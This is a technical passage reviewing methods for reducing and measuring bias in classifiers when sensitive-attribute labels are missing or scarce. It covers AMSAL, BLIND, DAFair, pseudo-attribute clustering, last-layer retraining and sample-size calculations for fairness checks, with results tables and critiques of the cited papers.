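H-SAL needs a profile text for every person, and other proxies need a name, an address or a separate classifier. Some methods need only the representations X and the task labels Y, and sometimes the approximate size of each group. They look for groups in the vectors or in the model's mistakes. This can work as well as recorded labels when the sensitive attribute is the strongest pattern in the data. When another pattern is stronger, the methods change that one instead, and a developer without recorded attribute labels may not notice.

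### Assigning people to groups from proportions

AMSAL, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a version of SAL for a developer who knows that, say, 45% of the people in a dataset are women, but not which ones. SAL needs each person's group to compute the cross-covariance matrix Ω. AMSAL starts with a guess and improves it:

1. Assign every person to a group at random.
2. Compute Ω as if the assignment were correct, and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which X and the assigned groups vary together most.
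3. Move each person to the group that best fits their position along these directions, while keeping each group's size within 20–30% of its known share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 100 times. Do all this from three random starts and keep the assignment with the strongest covariance.
5. Project out the directions, as in SAL, or pass the assignment to another erasure method such as INLP.

With two groups, step 2 finds the line between the averages of the assigned groups. Step 3 orders people along that line and cuts it at a point that gives acceptable sizes. If p is the share of people assigned to group 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the two average vectors, the quantity that AMSAL increases is proportional to

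$$p(1-p)\,\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert.$$

AMSAL therefore searches for the split that puts the two averages as far apart as possible. The k-means clustering algorithm does almost the same thing, but it squares the distance and doesn't limit the group sizes.

Shao and colleagues argue that the correct assignment will almost always give a stronger covariance than a random shuffle. Their proof has a gap because it assumes that X and Z both average zero at every value of the hidden variable that links them, which would make their covariance zero. The claim is still plausible, but finding the groups also requires the correct assignment to give a stronger covariance than every other systematic split, such as one by topic.

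Each cell in the table gives occupation accuracy on Bias in Bios, followed by the TPR gap in percentage points. The word-list method assigns gender by counting stereotypically male and female words.

| Source of the groups | BERT, INLP | BERT, SAL | FastText, INLP | FastText, SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 79%, 20 | 79%, 20 | 77%, 20 | 77%, 20 |
| AMSAL | 67%, 9 | 79%, 18 | 73%, 21 | 74%, 17 |
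| k-means | 68%, 8 | 79%, 18 | 69%, 19 | 73%, 17 |
| Word list | 68%, 8 | 79%, 18 | 74%, 10 | 76%, 12 |
| True labels | 68%, 8 | 79%, 18 | 74%, 9 | 76%, 12 |

With BERT, k-means recovered everyone's gender label, so INLP did as well as it did with true labels. AMSAL's assignment was only 85% correct, but the result was within a point of that with true labels, because erasure can find the right directions without a correct label for every person. With FastText, both algorithms assigned only about 55% of people correctly. INLP lowered accuracy by four points with AMSAL's assignment and didn't reduce the gap. With the k-means assignment, it lowered accuracy by eight points and left a 19-point gap. With true labels, INLP reduced the gap to 9 points.

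The biographies were the same in both cases, so the success with BERT depended on how that model arranges them. The texts still contained gendered words, as the word list's success shows, and clusters might follow gender less closely in texts without such words. The word list worked with both encoders, but only because someone had decided in advance to look for gender.

Both algorithms also separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly in GloVe. This is an easy test because it used only words from the two ends of the line between "he" and "she", 7,500 from each.

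AMSAL can handle several attributes by treating each combination as a group. Shao and colleagues tried this on about 3,000 tweets by 817 people who had given their age and gender in a survey. The task was to predict sentiment on a five-point scale. They measured the gap as the difference between groups in the spread of errors. AMSAL reduced the gender gap from 0.011 to 0.002 and the age gap from 0.031 to 0.026, about as much as true labels did, while the average error rose only from 0.745 to 0.754. But the gaps were already tiny, so this is weak evidence of a practical benefit.

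#### When the strongest pattern is the task

On the Twitter dialect data, AMSAL removed the wrong attribute. Half of the tweets were happy and half were in African-American English, so the proportions could not distinguish the sentiment split from the race split. The assignments matched race for 55–59% of tweets but matched sentiment for 74–76%. SAL then erased much of the sentiment information. Accuracy fell from 77% to 52%, and the TPR gap between the race groups rose from 14 to 17 points. With true race labels, SAL kept 76% accuracy and reduced the gap to 11 points.

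The encoder probably contributed to this failure. The vectors came from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis, and the sentiment labels came from emojis too.

Shao and colleagues' results don't support their claim that different proportions largely solve the problem. They repeated the test with 80% of tweets in one sentiment class and race still evenly split. The macro F1 score, which gives both sentiment classes equal weight, fell from 0.66 to 0.49 with AMSAL, but only to 0.65 with true labels. Always predicting the more common sentiment would score 0.44.

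To detect this failure, Shao and colleagues recommend comparing the group assignment with Y, which is known, and treating a close match as a warning. However, an assignment that doesn't match Y may still reflect writing style or topic instead of race.

### Why the data cannot identify the attribute

The dialect result illustrates a general limit. Suppose 400 surgeons differ in two traits, A and B, with 100 people for each combination. A classifier recognises 90% of the surgeons with trait A and 70% of those without it, and trait B makes no difference. If A means being a woman and B means being over 50, the gender gap is 20 points and the age gap is zero. If the meanings are swapped, the gender gap is zero and the age gap is 20 points.

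X, Y and the classifier's decisions are identical in both cases. An algorithm that uses only these must give the same answer in each, so it can't measure the gender gap correctly in both. For the same reason, an erasure method that removes one of the two traits will remove gender in only one case. In statistical terms, the sensitive attribute is not identifiable from X and Y, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

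Outside information can help identify which trait is the sensitive attribute. Knowing that 30% of the surgeons are women would help if only one trait had that frequency, but in the example both traits have a frequency of 50%. Without such information, a method needs an assumption about how the attribute shows up in the data. AMSAL assumes that the attribute produces the largest difference in averages, while error-based methods assume that the model uses it as a shortcut.

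### Protecting every group without naming it

The best reply to this argument is that a developer may be able to protect a group without identifying it. If further training raises the recognition rate to 90% for surgeons without trait A, the 20-point gap disappears, whether A stands for gender or age.

A simple inequality makes this more general. If L is the average loss over everyone and a group makes up at least a share α of the population, then

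$$\text{average loss in the group}\le\frac{L}{\alpha},$$

because the group's total loss can't exceed the population's. With an overall error rate of 5%, for example, any group that makes up a fifth of the population has an error rate of at most 25%. The same reasoning within a class limits the TPR gap. If no large group of surgeons has more than 10% of its members missed, the gap between any two such groups is at most 10 points.

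Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains for the worst case directly. It minimises the highest average loss over all populations Q that are close to the training population P:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\text{ near }P}\;E_Q[\ell(\theta)].$$

Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, point out that guarding against the worst possible population is often too pessimistic. That population may consist of unrelated hard cases that don't resemble any real group, and some of them may have wrong task labels.

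Adversarial reweighting, introduced in 2020, narrows the search for groups by training two models together. One model, the adversary, is trained to weight the training examples so that the weighted loss is as high as possible, while the main model is trained to minimize that loss. The adversary can raise the weight of a region where errors are common, but it can't easily single out scattered errors with nothing in common, so its worst cases are more like real groups.

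*Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (Ni, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared both approaches with its own method, Reckoner. The table shows accuracy, then the equalised-odds gap in percentage points. The gap is between racial groups on COMPAS and New Adult (an updated income dataset), and between genders on CelebA, where the task is to predict whether annotators called a face attractive.

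| Method | COMPAS | New Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 64.9%, 23.1 | 85.2%, 11.6 | 77.1%, 17.2 |
| Adversarial reweighting | 65.3%, 23.0 | 85.4%, 11.8 | 78.9%, 17.5 |
| Reckoner | 64.9%, 17.5 | 85.4%, 5.8 | 79.5%, 11.6 |

Reckoner builds on the finding that, on COMPAS, racial gaps in error rates were larger where a simple classifier was more confident. The gaps were at most 13 points among people for whom its confidence was below 60%, and 35–37 points where it was above 80%. Reckoner therefore trains one network on the confident cases and another on the uncertain ones, and repeatedly mixes the second network's weights into the first. It also adds learned noise to the inputs. Removing either the mixing or the noise changed the gaps by about a point at most, so it is unclear which part of the method makes the difference.

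Ni and colleagues don't compare these methods with plain training or with a method that uses recorded labels, so the results don't show how much of the original gap each one removed. They also note that DRO and adversarial reweighting aim to improve accuracy for whoever is worst off, which doesn't always make error rates equal.

### Reading bias from the model's errors

Just Train Twice is a simpler way to look for disadvantaged groups. It trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Orgad and Belinkov stopped training the first model after one or two passes through the data and repeated the examples it got wrong four to six times in the second model's training data. If the first model mostly identifies surgeons by phrases common in men's biographies, its errors will include many female surgeons, who will then get more weight in the second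 model's training. But if most errors come from ambiguous texts or wrong task labels, those examples will get most of the extra weight.

BLIND, which treats a predictable success or failure as a sign that the main model is using a shortcut, works during a single training run:

1. The encoder turns a text into a vector X, and the main classifier predicts Y from it.
2. A second linear classifier, the success detector, predicts from X whether the main classifier will be right. It does not see Y.
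3. The text's contribution to the main training loss is multiplied by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability that the detector gave to what actually happened, and γ sets the strength.
4. Both classifiers learn from their own losses, but only the main loss changes the encoder.

With γ = 2, a text gets a weight of 0.01 if the detector predicted its outcome with 90% confidence, and 0.25 if the confidence was 50%. In the version of this method that uses labels, the detector predicts gender or race instead of success, and everything else stays the same.

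Comparing the two versions therefore isolates what recorded labels add. Orgad and Belinkov trained on tweets, with 70% of the happy ones in African-American English and 70% of the sad ones in standard English, and tested on balanced data. The table shows BERT's accuracy followed by its TPR gap in percentage points. The control is BLIND with a detector trained on random labels.

| Method | Tweets, race | Biographies, gender |
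|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 77.9%, 26.7 | 86.4%, 13.6 |
| Control | 78.0%, 25.3 | 86.4%, 14.0 |
| BLIND | 76.1%, 24.0 | 82.6%, 13.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 76.7%, 19.4 | 84.6%, 13.6 |
| Labelled twin | 76.2%, 12.4 | 83.4%, 12.2 |
| Deleting names and pronouns | – | 86.3%, 12.3 |

On tweets, BLIND and the version of it that uses group labels were equally accurate, but BLIND reduced the gap by 2.7 points and the labelled version by 14.3. Just Train Twice did better than BLIND, although Orgad and Belinkov used group labels to help choose Just Train Twice's settings. On biographies, BLIND left the TPR gap unchanged and lost almost four points of accuracy, but it lowered the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women from 0.81 to 0.69. Deleting names and pronouns lowered the correlation about as much, to 0.70, with a smaller gap and almost no loss of accuracy.

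The control makes the BLIND result on tweets look even weaker, because it produced about half of BLIND's reduction in the gap even though its detector learned nothing useful. (The paper's main results give 48.0 points for this control, but that can't be right, because the two class gaps add up to only 44.3. The appendix gives 25.3.) With DeBERTa, a different language model, the gap was 24.3 points for both BLIND and the control, compared with 27.0 for plain training. Orgad and Belinkov found that BLIND differed significantly from plain training and the control did not, but this doesn't mean that BLIND and the control differ from each other.

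The success detector also seems to have learned little. Orgad and Belinkov take its accuracy, 76% on tweets and 85% on biographies, as evidence that it works. But a detector that always predicted success would have scored almost as well, because the main model was right for 76% of test tweets and 83% of test biographies. On tweets, the detector gave the true outcome a probability above 50% for 94% of the main model's successes and 22% of its failures, so BLIND mostly reduces the weight of examples that the model already gets right. The corresponding figures for the labelled detector were 73% and 70%, so the two versions act on quite different examples.

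Orgad and Belinkov also measured leakage, using a linear probe and a score that is higher when the probe learns the attribute quickly as well as accurately. As γ increased, gender and race became harder to extract, even though BLIND never used either attribute. Accuracy on the main task also tends to fall as γ rises, so the vectors may contain less information overall. On biographies, leakage fell while the TPR gap stayed the same, which again shows that one measure can't replace the other.

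#### Naming the attribute in a sentence

A developer can supply the missing outside information without collecting data about individuals. *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2024) presents DAFair, a method that uses pairs of sentences such as "This biography is about a man" and "This biography is about a woman". ChatGPT wrote ten pairs for each task. During training, the model encodes four randomly chosen pairs and compares each biography's vector with them. A penalty pushes the vector towards being equally similar to both sentences in a pair.

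With BERT, DAFair reduced the race gap on tweets from 25.3 to 21.7 points, compared with 22.7 for BLIND and 23.7 for Just Train Twice. On biographies, it reduced the gender gap from 14.7 to 12.3 points, compared with 13.8 for BLIND and 14.2 for Just Train Twice. The differences on tweets are within the variation between runs, but the advantage on biographies is clearer. DAFair lost one to two points of accuracy. Given enough labels, ordinary erasure methods left smaller gaps.

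The sentences determine which attribute to target, and the penalty then relies on the language model's associations with the words in them. This approach should work best for attributes that people often write about. It also requires the developer to list the groups, so it does not protect a group that nobody thought of.

### Clusters as pseudo-attributes

Image researchers usually study this problem with deliberately unbalanced data. In CelebA, most blond people are women, so a model that detects blond hair may rely on gender and miss blond men. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds, so a model may learn the background instead of the bird. These studies measure disparity by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any combination of label and attribute.

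The standard method with recorded labels is Group DRO, which replaces "all nearby populations" with the recorded groups and minimises the highest average loss in any of them. Seo and colleagues replace the recorded groups with clusters, which they call pseudo-attributes. They first train an ordinary network for 100 rounds and notice that images with the same label and the same gender end up close together in its vectors. They then run k-means within each class and train a new network in which every image in cluster k has the weight

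$$\omega_k=\frac{\text{average loss in cluster }k}{\text{number of images in cluster }k}.$$

The combined weight of the images in a cluster therefore equals the cluster's average loss. A cluster of ten images of blond men with a high average loss can count for more than a cluster of 10,000 images of blond women with a low one.

| Task (attribute) | Plain training | Clusters | Group DRO with labels |
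|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (gender) | 41.0% | 82.5% | 87.9% |
| Heavy make-up (gender) | 17.4% | 39.8% | 21.4% |
| Arched eyebrows (gender) | 34.8% | 54.4% | 69.4% |
| Average of 22 facial features (gender) | 39.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Type of bird | 62.4% | 71.4% | 80.8% |

On faces, the clusters worked as well as gender labels on average, although results for individual features varied widely in both directions. On Waterbirds, the clusters achieved only about half the improvement that labels did. Gender is one of the main ways face images differ, so clusters are likely to follow it, as they did for BERT biographies.

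The size of a cluster mattered more than its loss. For blond hair, dividing by size alone raised worst-group accuracy from 41.0% to 76.6%, while using loss alone raised it to 57.4%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving more weight to any rare kind of image.

Clusters can also protect groups that the labels leave out. Seo and colleagues compared training with clusters to Group DRO trained with gender labels, measuring average accuracy over groups defined by gender and one other feature, such as wearing a necklace. Averaged over 25 such features, training with clusters did better on seven of the eight tasks, usually by one to three points. This supports the worst-case reply to the identifiability argument, since a recorded label directs protection to the attribute that someone chose to record.

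### Label-free methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods come closer to recorded labels. In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to find the attribute. They train the generator to describe each image with a small set of numerical "concepts", which ideally stand for separate properties such as hair or gender. They then train a simple classifier to predict the task label from the concepts. They look at the images it classifies most confidently, select the concepts that most influence its predictions in both classes, and use those concepts to sort the images into two pseudo-groups.

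Debiasing then trains two branches of one image model, one on the task and one on the pseudo-groups. It projects each branch's classifier directions out of the other's vectors. Group DRO adds weight to whichever combination of label and pseudo-group has the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In the coloured-digit task, the model must tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, but colour is closely associated with the answer in training.

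| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA, blond hair | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.3% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| Found by the generator | 83.3% | 88.7% | 88.4% |
| True labels | 90.4% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| Generator plus a second label-free method | 90.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |

The first three rows use the same training method and settings, so the differences between them show how much the labels help. The pseudo-groups worked almost as well as gender labels on CelebA but scored about seven points lower than true labels on Waterbirds. The full method in the last row adds groups from XRM, an earlier label-free method, and roughly matches the version with true labels alone. Adding XRM's groups might have improved that version too. CPT, an older method that uses recorded groups, reached 93.5% on Waterbirds, 92.0% on CelebA and 91.3% on the digits.

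The pseudo-groups on CelebA were least accurate for the group where accuracy mattered most. They matched the recorded gender for 98.7% of training images in one blond group but only 50.3% in the other, which under the dataset's usual coding is blond men. Debiasing still worked, so the groups don't need to be very accurate to direct extra weight to the right images. But Zhao and colleagues assume that the concepts that best predict the label are spurious. If the most predictive concept were hair colour, the method would target for removal information the model needs, as AMSAL did with sentiment. They also chose the version of each model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

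#### Learning groups for accuracy instead of parity

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, drop the aim of equal error rates. Their method trains a small network that sorts people into groups, together with a separate classifier for each group. The goal is for each group's classifier to be at least as accurate for its members as both a single classifier for everyone and any other group's classifier.

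Learned groups gave higher accuracy than groups based on a recorded attribute. On Adult, accuracy was 83.4% with learned groups, 80.7% with separate classifiers by race, and 81.3% with a single classifier. On German Credit, it was 74.2% with learned groups, 65.9% with separate classifiers by sex, and 70.7% with a single classifier. However, German Credit's sex column is unreliable, and the dataset has only 1,000 people, so splitting it leaves few examples for each classifier. The learned version is also more flexible because it uses a neural network to choose between classifiers, so its higher accuracy may not come from finding more meaningful groups.

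The fairness score is the share of people for whom no other classifier would have given a better result. Learned groups scored higher than recorded ones on German Credit (90.6% against 78.9%) and slightly lower on Adult (90.7% against 91.6%). But the score would be 100% if every group had the same classifier, because there would be no other classifier to compare it with. The score also doesn't compare error rates between men and women or between races, so it can't show whether learned groups would reduce a TPR gap.

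#### When the assumed proportions are wrong

*Fairness Without Labels* (Dong, Manzano Rodríguez et al., 2025) uses assumed proportions to improve a classifier that predicts gender from faces. Gender is both the task label Y and the attribute across which fairness is measured, which makes the problem easier than finding an unknown Z. On a test set of mostly East Asian faces, the original classifier correctly classified 97.9% of men and 48.6% of women.

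The researchers ran the classifier on unlabelled photographs from FairFace, a racially balanced dataset, and kept the predictions with at least 90% confidence. They then selected equal numbers of predicted men and women and retrained the classifier on its own predictions. Accuracy was then 82.4% for men and 77.3% for women. Without the balancing step, it was 97.4% for men and 54.1% for women. Retraining on FairFace's true gender labels gave 95.4% for men and 79.7% for women, which was more accurate for both groups than retraining on the balanced predictions but left a wider gap between them.

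Balancing helped because about half of the FairFace photographs show women. When Dong and colleagues used only photographs of East Asian women, balancing incorrectly labeled half of the training examples "man". Overall accuracy was 71.6% with balancing and 81.3% without it.

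## How many labels are needed for tuning and checking

Many methods that train without group labels still use them afterwards to choose settings and measure the result. Even papers about missing attributes usually assume that the attribute is recorded for a few people. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, for example, assumes a small sample with both the task label and the sensitive attribute, so that researchers can estimate the true disparity. A developer who can't label everyone may be able to label a few hundred people, so it matters how well tuning and checking work with that few labels.

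### Tuning without group labels

*Just Train Twice* (2021), which introduced the method of that name, tested how much the method relies on group labels for tuning. The main experiments used the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. A second set used the settings with the best average accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table shows worst-group test accuracy for Just Train Twice and two other methods that don't use group labels in training. Learning from Failure gives extra weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased model, and CVaR DRO minimises the average loss on the fraction of examples with the highest loss.

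| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Waterbirds, tuned without | CelebA, tuned with group labels | CelebA, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

Plain training reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA when its settings were chosen with group labels. All three debiasing methods scored lower than this when tuned without group labels, so here the tuning labels mattered more than the debiasing method.

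Average accuracy is a bad guide for tuning because the group that the intervention helps can be too small to affect it much. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA test data, so when Just Train Twice raised accuracy on them by 34 points over plain training, this added only 0.3 points to the average. But average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0% because the model made more mistakes on everyone else. A developer who maximises average accuracy will therefore tend to choose the weakest setting. Just Train Twice becomes plain training when the extra weight equals one, and its results without tuning labels are close to the 62.4% and 41.0% that Seo and colleagues measured for plain training in a different setup.

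Orgad and Belinkov avoid this problem in BLIND by choosing the strongest setting that keeps at least 95% of the best accuracy. They tried 20 combinations of γ, the strength of the reweighting, and a temperature that softens the success detector's predictions. The rule prefers a high γ and a low temperature, and it assumes that stronger settings reduce bias. They based this assumption on charts of accuracy and bias for all the combinations, which required group labels. Checking the assumption on a new task also requires labels. It did not hold for the TPR gap on BERT biographies, where BLIND's accuracy fell by most of what the rule allows but the gap did not shrink.

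The 95% threshold is also too loose when the task is hard. If a classifier has 61% accuracy on a balanced two-way task, the rule allows a drop of three points, more than a quarter of the classifier's advantage over guessing. If the best accuracy is below 52.6%, random guessing satisfies the rule. Orgad and Belinkov themselves encourage users to collect a small labelled validation set.

### Learning an erasure from 5,000 labels

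Some interventions need few labels for learning. In their 2022 paper on SAL, Shao and colleagues trained the sentiment classifier on 100,000 tweets but gave the erasure methods race labels for only 5,000 of them, repeating this with ten random subsets. Each cell shows accuracy followed by the TPR gap in percentage points, with two directions removed for SAL.

| Ratio in training data | SAL, all labels | SAL, 5,000 labels | INLP, all labels | INLP, 5,000 labels |
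|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76%, 11 | 76%, 11 | 76%, 12 | 57%, 2 |
| 60% | 75%, 9 | 75%, 9 | 75%, 19 | 59%, 3 |
| 70% | 74%, 11 | 73%, 12 | 74%, 26 | 57%, 5 |
| 80% | 72%, 18 | 71%, 17 | 52%, 1 | 57%, 8 |

SAL lost almost nothing. It only has to estimate how the groups' average vectors differ, and a few thousand people are enough for a fairly accurate average. INLP trains a series of classifiers, and with fewer examples each one is more likely to fit chance differences. Projecting out the directions these classifiers found probably removed sentiment information, which would explain INLP's low accuracy. SAL was less reliable with a single direction. At a ratio of 50%, its gap was 41 points with 5,000 labels and 14 points with all of them, and the paper doesn't explain this.

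### Using labels to choose between guesses

Shao and colleagues also tested a partly labelled version of AMSAL, the method that guesses each person's group from the vectors. This version has labels for 20% of the examples and keeps the guessed assignment that best matches them, rather than the one with the strongest covariance. The cells again show accuracy and the TPR gap, with the erasure method in brackets.

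| Data | No labels | 20% labelled | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, BERT (SAL) | 79%, 18 | 79%, 18 | 79%, 18 |
| Biographies, BERT (INLP) | 67%, 9 | 67%, 8 | 68%, 8 |
| Biographies, FastText (SAL) | 74%, 17 | 76%, 18 | 76%, 12 |
| Biographies, FastText (INLP) | 73%, 21 | 74%, 16 | 74%, 9 |
| Tweets, balanced (SAL) | 52%, 17 | 57%, 29 | 76%, 11 |
| Tweets, balanced (INLP) | 77%, 14 | 75%, 8 | 74%, 10 |

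With BERT, the partly labelled version matched the oracle, but the unlabelled version came close too. With FastText, the partly labelled version recovered less than half of INLP's missing improvement and none of SAL's. On tweets, INLP did as well as with full labels, while SAL removed most of the sentiment information and doubled the original 14-point gap. The labels can only be used to choose the best of the available guesses, all of which matched sentiment more closely than race.

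The labels would have been more useful if SAL had learned from them directly. The tweet experiment used 30,000 examples, so a fifth of them would provide up to 6,000 labels. In the 2022 experiment, SAL reached 76% accuracy and an 11-point gap with only 5,000 labelled tweets from the same source, encoded by the same network.

The partly labelled version did match the oracle on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. The score is the share of pairs for which a language model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, so 50% is ideal. Across four models, three attributes and two erasure methods, the scores were identical to the oracle's in 21 of 24 cases and within 0.4 points in the rest. For gender in BERT, SAL reduced the score from 57.3% to 51.5% with either partial or full labels. For religion, however, SAL moved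 all four models' scores further from 50% even with every label, so matching the oracle was not useful there.

### Retraining only the last layer

Training only a small part of the network with group labels also reduces the number needed. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is based on the assumption that ordinary training already produces useful features but gives misleading ones too much weight in the last layer. It retrains only that layer, using held-out data and giving each group equal influence. As *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) explains, a small dataset is enough because the last layer usually has several orders of magnitude fewer parameters than the whole network. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) found that applying Group DRO to the last layer alone could compete with full Group DRO with a fraction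 of the group labels.

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) compares versions of last-layer retraining that use different numbers of labels. One balances only the task classes, such as blond and non-blond, and needs no group labels even for tuning. Another, called SELF, finetunes the last layer on examples where the finished network's predictions differ from those it made earlier in training. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments whether or not they mention a demographic identity, and the MultiNLI task is to determine whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another.

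| Method | Group labels used for | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced training | nothing | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Class-balanced last layer | nothing | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF | tuning | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR | last layer, tuning | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |
| Group DRO | all training data, tuning | 90.7% | 90.6% | 80.4% | 73.5% |

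On CelebA, DFR used group labels for about 9,900 held-out photographs and came within four points of Group DRO, which used group labels for all 162,770 training photographs. These counts exclude the labels used for tuning.

The Waterbirds results are weaker evidence for doing without labels. The Waterbirds validation set, which supplies the held-out data, has half of each type of bird on land and half on water. Somebody who knew the backgrounds created that balance, so every method that trains on this data benefits from group information. The CelebA validation set is about as unbalanced as the training data, and the version without group labels scored 13 points lower than DFR on CelebA. On MultiNLI, the version without labels did worse than ordinary class-balanced training.

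LaBonte and colleagues also report that SELF performs well with only 1% of the tuning labels. That is six photographs on Waterbirds and about 100 on CelebA, which would include one blond man on average. These are too few to measure worst-group accuracy, so the most likely explanation is that SELF works about equally well at most of the settings tried. A method that isn't sensitive to its settings needs few labels for tuning, but a developer still needs enough to check the result.

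### Filling in missing labels by clustering

Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, tried to extend a partial set of group labels to a whole dataset. Dataset distillation replaces a large training set with a few synthetic examples, here ten images per class, and can amplify bias. Their method, COBRA, gives each group equal influence on the synthetic images, so it needs a group label for every real image.

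The researchers hid some of the group labels and used k-means to cluster all the images by their pixels. They then gave each unlabelled image the most common known label in its cluster. The table shows the largest TPR gap between any two groups in any class, in percentage points.

| Data | No correction | All labels | 75% known | 50% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 100.0 | 14.7 | 18.2 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
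| Clothing on coloured backgrounds | 100.0 | 33.8 | 38.5 | 42.0 | 60.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 |
| Faces | 44.8 | 15.7 | 34.6 | 39.3 | 35.5 | 38.8 | 41.6 |
| Objects in colour or greyscale | 56.3 | 20.2 | 43.5 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 53.6 | 52.9 |

Clustering worked reasonably well on the digits and clothing as long as at least half of the labels were known. On faces, losing a quarter of the labels eliminated about two-thirds of the improvement.

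The results in the last two rows look even weaker beside a separate experiment in which Moslemi and colleagues deliberately gave a random half of the images the wrong group. With two groups, such labels contain no information about the true ones. The gap was still below the uncorrected one on both datasets, at 38.5 points on faces and 37.0 on objects, so some of COBRA's benefit must come from something other than the group labels. The gap on objects was larger, at 43.5 points, when 75% of the true labels were used and clustering filled in the rest, even though at most a quarter of the labels could then be wrong.

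So the errors from clustering did more damage than random errors, probably because a majority vote gives rare images the label of the more common images around them, and COBRA depends most on identifying the rare ones. A comparison with discarding the unlabelled images would show whether filling in the labels helped.

### How many people a check needs

The precision of a check depends mainly on m, the number of people in each group who truly belong to the class. The table uses the same standard-error formula as the Stack Exchange gender results and assumes a true positive rate of about 80%. A measured gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The last column is for comparing two models on the same people, assuming that one model is right and the other wrong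 for 10% of them. All figures are in percentage points.

| Positives per group | Standard error | Smallest significant gap | Gap detected 80% of the time | Standard error of a change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 | 11.1 | 15.8 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| 2,500 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.9 |

A hundred positives per group can be enough to detect a severe problem. Under the table's assumptions, a 16.5-point gap, like the one for surgeons, would be statistically significant in more than 80% of such samples. But many interventions change a gap by only two or three points, and measuring such a small change reliably takes thousands of positives.

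The total number of people to label can be much larger than m. A developer who labels random CelebA photographs needs to label about 11,000 to find 100 of blond men. If hair colour is already known, as task labels usually are, labelling only the photographs of blond people reduces this to about 1,500. The CelebA test set has only 180 photographs of blond men, so the difference between SELF and DFR there corresponds to about six photographs.

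Tuning and checking also need separate groups of labeled people. If 20 settings are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the one with the best score will look, on average, about 1.9 standard errors better than it is. Testing all the settings on the same people makes their errors more alike, which reduces this overestimate, but the best score will still tend to be too good.

### Correcting a proxy estimate with a small sample

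Predicted groups can make a small labelled sample go further. The proxy gives a precise but possibly biased estimate for a large population, and the labelled people show how large the bias is:

$$\text{corrected gap}=\text{proxy gap}_{\text{large}}+(\text{true gap}-\text{proxy gap})_{\text{labelled}}.$$

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. In the town where a lender decides by neighbourhood, the proxy shows a gap of 20 points when the true gap is 12. Suppose an auditor collects recorded groups for a random sample of applicants and finds a gap of 13.5 points by recorded group and 21 by neighbourhood. The proxy overstates the gap by 7.5 points in this sample, and subtracting that from the original 20 gives a corrected estimate of 12.5 points.

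This works even when the proxy's errors are related to the decisions, because the auditor measures the effect of those errors directly in the sample. However, the sample must represent the whole population. If only people who trust the company reveal their group, the correction may be wrong for everyone else. The auditor also can't use people from the proxy's training data, because the proxy will make fewer errors on them.

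The gain in precision depends on the proxy's error rate e. If the groups are equally large, the gap is small, and errors are equally common in both groups and unrelated to the outcome, the standard error is

$$2\sqrt{e}$$

times that of the labelled sample alone, ignoring the small error from the large population. A proxy that is wrong for 10% of people reduces it by 37%, so 400 labelled positives per group are worth 1,000. At a 25% error rate, the benefit disappears, and with a worse proxy the correction adds more noise than it removes. Multiplying both proxy gaps by 1 − 2e avoids this and changes the factor to

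$$2\sqrt{e(1-e)},$$

which is never above one. But even then, a proxy with a 25% error rate reduces the standard error by only 13%.

### Small groups and combinations of groups

Small samples can miss discrimination against people who belong to several groups at once. Suppose a developer labels 800 surgeons, of whom 400 are women and 40 are women from one ethnic minority. The sample can reliably detect a gender gap of about 8 points. But a gap between the 40 minority women and everyone else would have to be at least 18 points to be detected reliably. If the measured gap for these women is zero, the true gap could still be as much as about 13 points in either direction.

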